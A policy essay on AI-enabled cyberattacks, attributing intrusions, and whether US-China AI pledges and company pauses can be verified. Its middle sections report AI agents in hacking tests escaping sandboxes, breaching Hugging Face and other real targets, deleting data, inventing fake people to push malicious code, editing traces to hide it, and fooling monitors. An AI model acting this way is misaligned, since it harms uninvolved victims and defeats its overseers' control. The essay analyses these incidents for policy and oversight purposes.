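Developers can try to make an open model less useful for attack by removing dangerous material from its training data. Unlike a provider's monitoring, this filtering could still have some effect after the weights are public, but users may be able to reverse it. UK AISI tested the method on open protein models and found that it worked, but that the effect might not last if users trained the models further. Filtering out hacking material would also make a model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers.

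A government that runs its own model is just as hard to monitor. If an intelligence service has a copy on a classified network, the developer may see neither the requests nor the results. Some commercial customers also have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their data, and VPN Central says OpenAI may restrict access to its hacking models in such cases. A provider can't impose that restriction on a government that already holds the model's weights.

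State-linked groups have used commercial models anyway, perhaps because these were better or more convenient than anything they could run themselves. As open models improve, these groups will have less reason to use commercial ones. Engineers are developing attestation and network-recording systems for data centres that could cover private copies of models, but only if the government concerned agreed to install them.

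### Did anybody order the attack?

A state that discovers an intrusion has to work out who was behind it, and now also whether anyone was behind it at all. It may be facing a deliberate attack by another government, criminals misusing a model, or an agent that went beyond its instructions. The sophistication of an intrusion used to help identify who was responsible, because few criminals could match a state's hackers. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report says that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits.

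#### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent system". According to SecurityBrief UK, the company did not know which model the intruder used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement.

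The intruders were OpenAI's agents taking a hacking test. OpenAI later explained that the agents had used a previously unknown flaw in a software service to get from a closed test environment to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them with the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and copied four private collections of code.

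OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's research network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July other staff found that someone or something had taken over the software service. They made repairs and let testing resume on 7 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day, a week after the intrusion ended.

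To the victim, stolen credentials and copied code could equally be signs of espionage or crime. If the victim had been a ministry in a rival state, its investigators might have traced the attack to an American company and suspected the US government. American officials could truthfully have denied ordering the attack, but they could not have explained it, because OpenAI did not yet have an explanation either.

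Anthropic's own incidents went unnoticed for longer. Its models were told during hacking exercises that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment left them connected. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading data and deleting records. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July 2026 and did not find a fourth, from January, until August.

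#### The British test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

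In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people who pressed the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

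Fake identities and hidden traffic look like the work of a spy agency. If investigators had traced the attack, they would have reached British government computers, but the government had not ordered it. Investigators can therefore correctly trace an attack to a machine, or even to a government office, and still misjudge the intent behind it.

#### Is the agent's own explanation reliable?

An operator accused of such an attack could publish the agent's written reasoning. In July, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for simulations, as their reasoning often stated. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's statements.

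*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers replayed the British incident in a simulation, giving the model up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every replay. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 replays.

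An agent's reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the malicious package because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. But the company's monitors that block harmful actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably in tests.

The instructions people gave the agent are better evidence of what they wanted. In the British case, staff had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. But a government could make an attack likely without ordering one, by giving an agent an impossible task and leaving it connected to the internet. When Anthropic recreated an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. An investigator would therefore need to see the model's settings and connections as well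 as its instructions.

Investigators could also run the same model on the same task to see whether it attacks again. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in 32%. Six other models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them never did. A claim that an agent acted alone is more plausible for a model with a record like Mythos 5's. Such tests are not conclusive, because some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently elsewhere.

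#### Which evidence separates the three explanations?

The entries in this table are judgements based on the cases above.

| Evidence | Deliberate state attack | Criminal misuse | Agent without orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Serves a government's interests | Has data to sell or money to extort | Seems useful for an assigned task |
| After the break-in | Quiet collection of information | A ransom demand or a sale | Use of what it took to continue the task |
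| Instructions | People chose or approved the target | People chose or approved the target | A different target, or none outside the test |
| Operator's likely response | Silence or denial | Silence or a demand | A warning to the victim, once somebody notices |

Victims can usually see only what was targeted and what happened afterwards. Anthropic linked the Russian-speaking operator to a known state-backed group largely through the operator's methods and choice of targets. This approach works for a long campaign with many victims, but a single break-in is much harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents, for example, had chosen a target that would have made sense for an industrial spy. A state could also stage a ransom demand to make its operation look criminal, or blame an AI agent after getting caught.

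An operator's claim that an attack was accidental is more convincing if it comes before any accusation. While OpenAI was still working out what had happened, it asked Hugging Face to replace exposed credentials, and it later gave outside researchers a role in assessing the agents' behaviour. A government trying to keep access to a rival's network would lose that access by sending such a warning, which makes the warning more credible. Governments could send these warnings through a channel for AI incidents, but only after the operator notices the attack. OpenAI noticed six days after the break-in ended, and Anthropic took about seven months in its slowest case.

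## What have governments agreed on AI, and can the promises be checked?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This is the most practical promise about AI that the two governments have made to each other. None of these promises includes a way to check whether either government keeps it, although outsiders could sometimes find out anyway.

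### What the two governments announced

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that Bessent had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but had not explained how it would work. The AI talks took place during trade consultations, so the dialogue began among officials who normally negotiate tariffs.

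Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "Super Intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But specialists usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to hide an embarrassing incident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

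Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

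### What did November produce?

Both governments had scheduled another round of the dialogue for November. In a speech on the 10th, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also presented the coming summit in Shenzhen as a chance to advance the dialogue.

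Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not say what the guardrails are. The next day Bessent described a further agreement in a television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He worded it in three ways:

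- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different promises. Using a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first promise but perhaps not the others. A general who ordered a campaign and left thousands of individual strikes to software would break the first, possibly the second, but not the third.

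The official Chinese account does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That could include military AI, but it could equally mean preventing a model from escaping a laboratory. The military pledge therefore rests on an American official's account of a conversation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

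By early December there was no public sign that the separate dialogue round had taken place. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the round as due in November, in a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Officials may have met privately, or may have counted the summit as the round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

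### Promises from 2023 and 2024

The United States and China had held AI talks before. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, mainly because of how they were staffed, according to the Asia Society.

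Neither government has publicly withdrawn the Lima statement, and Bessent's version of the Shenzhen pledge would cover nuclear weapons too. A system that could order a nuclear launch by itself would be a clear breach. Foreign governments would probably not learn of one before its first use, unless a defector or a spy told them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to ensure it could retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. The system became public only in 1993, and outsiders then argued about whether it needed a human to act. Former Soviet officers said that a small crew in a bunker would have made the final decision.

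A subtler failure is more likely, in which software assesses an attack, recommends a response and leaves a president four minutes to accept it. The president would still decide, as the Lima statement requires, but would have little to go on except the software's advice.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is broader. Governments that endorse it agree, among other things, to test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed from November 2023 left this out. By late 2024 almost 60 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia were not among them.

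The declaration is not binding. An army might breach it by deploying a targeting system without testing it properly. Its own country's auditors or legislators could discover this, but foreigners would probably learn of it only after an accident. Neither government mentioned the declaration in its published account of the 2026 summits. In February 2026, both declined to sign a newer text on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Reuters. About 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it.

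### Would anyone notice a missing warning?

The incident channel would not serve its purpose if a government knew of a serious incident affecting the other country and kept quiet. The victim might find the intrusion without help, but it would also have to show that the other government had known about it. That is difficult when companies take days or months to notice what their own agents have done, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. If a warning arrived a month late, the government could have withheld it, or the company could have been slow to notice the incident.

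A reporting deadline could start when the operator noticed the incident, but the other country would then have to trust the operator's record of that time. The company would also have to tell its own government promptly, and Lim and Kok pointed out that the plan gave the private sector no role. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch similarly failed to reach the people who needed it.

The channel would also miss many incidents. ChinaTechNews.com mentions an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June 2026. A channel between the US and China would not have helped, because the Australian government was the one that needed a warning.

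#### Should reporting be compulsory?

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, argues that the U.S.-China channel on AI incidents should be more than a verbal promise and that the two governments should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* instead recommends a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, kept working by regular exchanges outside emergencies.

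A voluntary reporting channel is easier to agree on, and was probably the best the two governments could get quickly. But when reporting is voluntary, silence doesn't prove bad faith, just as China's late missile notice in July 2026 didn't. If reporting were compulsory, failing to report an incident would at least be a breach, and therefore better evidence of bad faith.

logogram would also send clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. This seems sensible until someone has to apply it. When Hugging Face discovered its intruder, it could not have said whether a state, a criminal or a stray agent was responsible. An operator can answer that question sooner than a victim, so the channel would work best if the country where the agent came from had to call first, even before it was sure what had happened.

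The governments may also disagree about what is serious. 玉渊谭天 puts a shared definition of major risk first, and includes damage to social trust from deepfakes among its concerns. Lonergan noted that China judges AI partly by its risks to the Communist Party's rule. If an American chatbot spread forbidden political material in China, Beijing might call it an incident while Washington considered it free speech. A narrow first list, perhaps covering unauthorised access to hospitals, power grids and military networks, would avoid that disagreement.

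### Why "a human decides" is hard to check

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how little human involvement can guarantee. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

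Press reports citing American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

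If Amodei's description holds for Minab, a person approved the strike, so it complied with all three versions of the Shenzhen pledge. The important questions are what that person knew, how long they had to decide, and whether they could have refused.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the approvals around the clock, each target would have had about 14 minutes of one officer's time. That may be enough to check a current photograph against a list of schools, but far too little if the file is long and the photograph is old. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets weeks earlier, so outsiders who count the explosions can't tell from their pace how much time or care went into reviewing each target.

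An investigator with full access could do much better, using records such as when each approval was given, what the officer's screen showed and how often officers rejected a recommendation. These records would still need interpretation, because an officer who never rejects a target may be careless or may have an excellent system. Armies could tell which by slipping known mistakes into exercises and counting how many the officers catch, much as airport security services test their staff with images of fake weapons.

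A rival is unlikely to get such records during a war, because they would reveal how an army finds its targets and how fast it can strike. The trade-off between detection and disclosure is severe here. A state could publish the results of its own exercises, but it could choose only the flattering ones. The Minab case also suggests that access may not be enough. The United States government had all the evidence and had still published no account almost nine months later. A foreign government checking the pledge would depend on the United States' willingness to explain itself.

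### Proposals for building confidence

Lists of confidence-building measures for AI are older than the current talks. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) suggested rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and areas where states would not send such vehicles. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) listed six measures, including hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and joint exercises. Many companies now publish such descriptions, and the new channel is a version of incident sharing. Rules for autonomous vehicles have made less progress, although other states can see a drone enter a forbidden area.

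Lonergan argued that the US-China dialogue should be judged as a confidence-building measure, because it would neither slow AI development nor change the balance of power. This is a fair standard for the incident channel, which needs only to prevent a misreading. It suits the human-control pledge less well, because a promise not to let machines start military operations limits what an army may do, and the other side will want to know whether the army is keeping it.

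Shih and colleagues start from that need and examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The Shenzhen pledge shows why the first step matters. Nobody can test the claim that "humans remain in control", but inspectors could test a more specific one, such as "two named officers approve every launch order, and the system keeps a signed record of both approvals". An auditor could inspect the record, cryptography could show that nobody had altered it, and the launch equipment could be built to reject any order without two signatures. These checks would not show whether either officer had thought about the order.

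Brundage proposed paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims about AI. One of his examples was an army that ignores its own rules on keeping a human involved in decisions to kill. This is probably the only measure here that could reveal when human approval is only a formality, because the officers giving it know how little time they have. Brundage accepted that a scheme would need safeguards, especially for military whistleblowers, as well as protection against invented reports.

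Brundage also suggested that armed forces might eventually test one another's AI systems. He based the idea on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The host could cheat by presenting a safer version of a model than the one it uses. Brundage thought armed forces were not ready for this and recommended starting with companies. That order makes sense because companies already let outsiders test their models and have fewer secrets whose exposure could lose a war.

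Other proposals would make contact routine. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue informed by the military maritime talks that the two countries have held since 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. The maritime talks have a mixed record, because China cut them off in 2022 along with other military contacts, and they resumed only in 2024. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before a crisis. A weekly test message would be the easiest way to begin. It would show within days if one side had stopped answering, and it would make silence during a crisis more informative.

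Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither government wants such groups to succeed, so neither gives up much by cooperating. Abiri instead proposed, as a next step, that the two governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a model. Outsiders could read each country's rules and see when a model came out, but would still have to take the required tests largely on trust.

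### Suspicion in both capitals

Trump dismissed warnings that AI could threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media called similar warnings from Amodei fearmongering meant to help the United States. ChinaTechNews.com reported that the rhetoric had since softened. Xi has repeatedly endorsed human control of AI.

The United States and China are still competing over AI. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, which China denied. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the human-control pledge had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview described American leadership as the best defence against "dangerous"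 Chinese models.

The sceptics have a good case against measures that would slow one side more than the other, but their case against the incident channel is weaker. A country gives up little by sending a warning, and an unexplained attack could do both countries great harm. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thought the two sides could easily set up such a mechanism but doubted they would use it effectively, and the record of the US-Chinese defence hotline supports that doubt.

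### Are company pauses a credible signal?

Two American companies slowed their work in autumn 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable ones.

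Some of these promises would be much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has released a new model, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it has started training one. Satellite images cannot show this, and even power readings might not distinguish the main run from the smaller-scale research that Anthropic said would continue. The cloud companies that supply its chips might notice thousands of them working on one job, but they have a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Six weeks is also long enough to complete a large run in secret. Only employees would know whether the company had observed the 14-day wait.

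The training delay was also fairly weak evidence that a company cared about safety, because a company that didn't could easily accept such a short delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, an American research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026). The release pause is easier to check, and it is also stronger evidence because a company that holds back a finished product can lose customers to rivals.

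Chinese officials have another reason for doubt. In September Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Given that view, they may take a pause as a sign that Anthropic fears its own models, but they are unlikely to conclude that it would accept falling behind. Anthropic could make the delay more persuasive by letting an independent auditor examine its chip records for those six weeks and publish a yes-or-no finding.

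### What outsiders could observe

The entries are judgements. Those for the 2026 promises assume that the governments meant what their published words suggest.

| Promise or measure | What would count as a breach | Who could see it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | No meeting | Both governments; the public, if they announce meetings | By the agreed date |
| US-China incident channel | Knowing of a serious incident and not reporting it | The victim, with evidence that the other side knew | Days to months, or never |
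| Sharing of testing practice | Sharing nothing, or methods nobody uses | The other government, for the first; company staff, for the second | Weeks for the first; unpredictable for the second |
| Human involvement in military decisions (Shenzhen) | A major operation that no human approved | The army concerned | Probably after the operation, if at all |
| Human control of nuclear use (Lima) | A system able to order a launch alone | Insiders and perhaps foreign intelligence | Possibly not before use |
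| Political Declaration | Deploying badly tested military AI | The state's own auditors; others after an accident | Months or years |
| Anthropic's release pause | A general release before the filters improve | Anyone for the release; mainly staff and testers for the filters | The same day for the release |
| Anthropic's training delay | Starting the main run early | Staff, and perhaps cloud suppliers | Days for them; unclear for others |
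| Weekly test messages (suggested above) | An unanswered message | The sender | Within a week |
| Signed records of launch approvals (suggested above) | A missing or altered signature | An auditor with access | At the next audit |
| Rewards for whistleblowers (Brundage) | Not a promise, but could expose breaches of the others | Whoever receives the report | When somebody comes forward |
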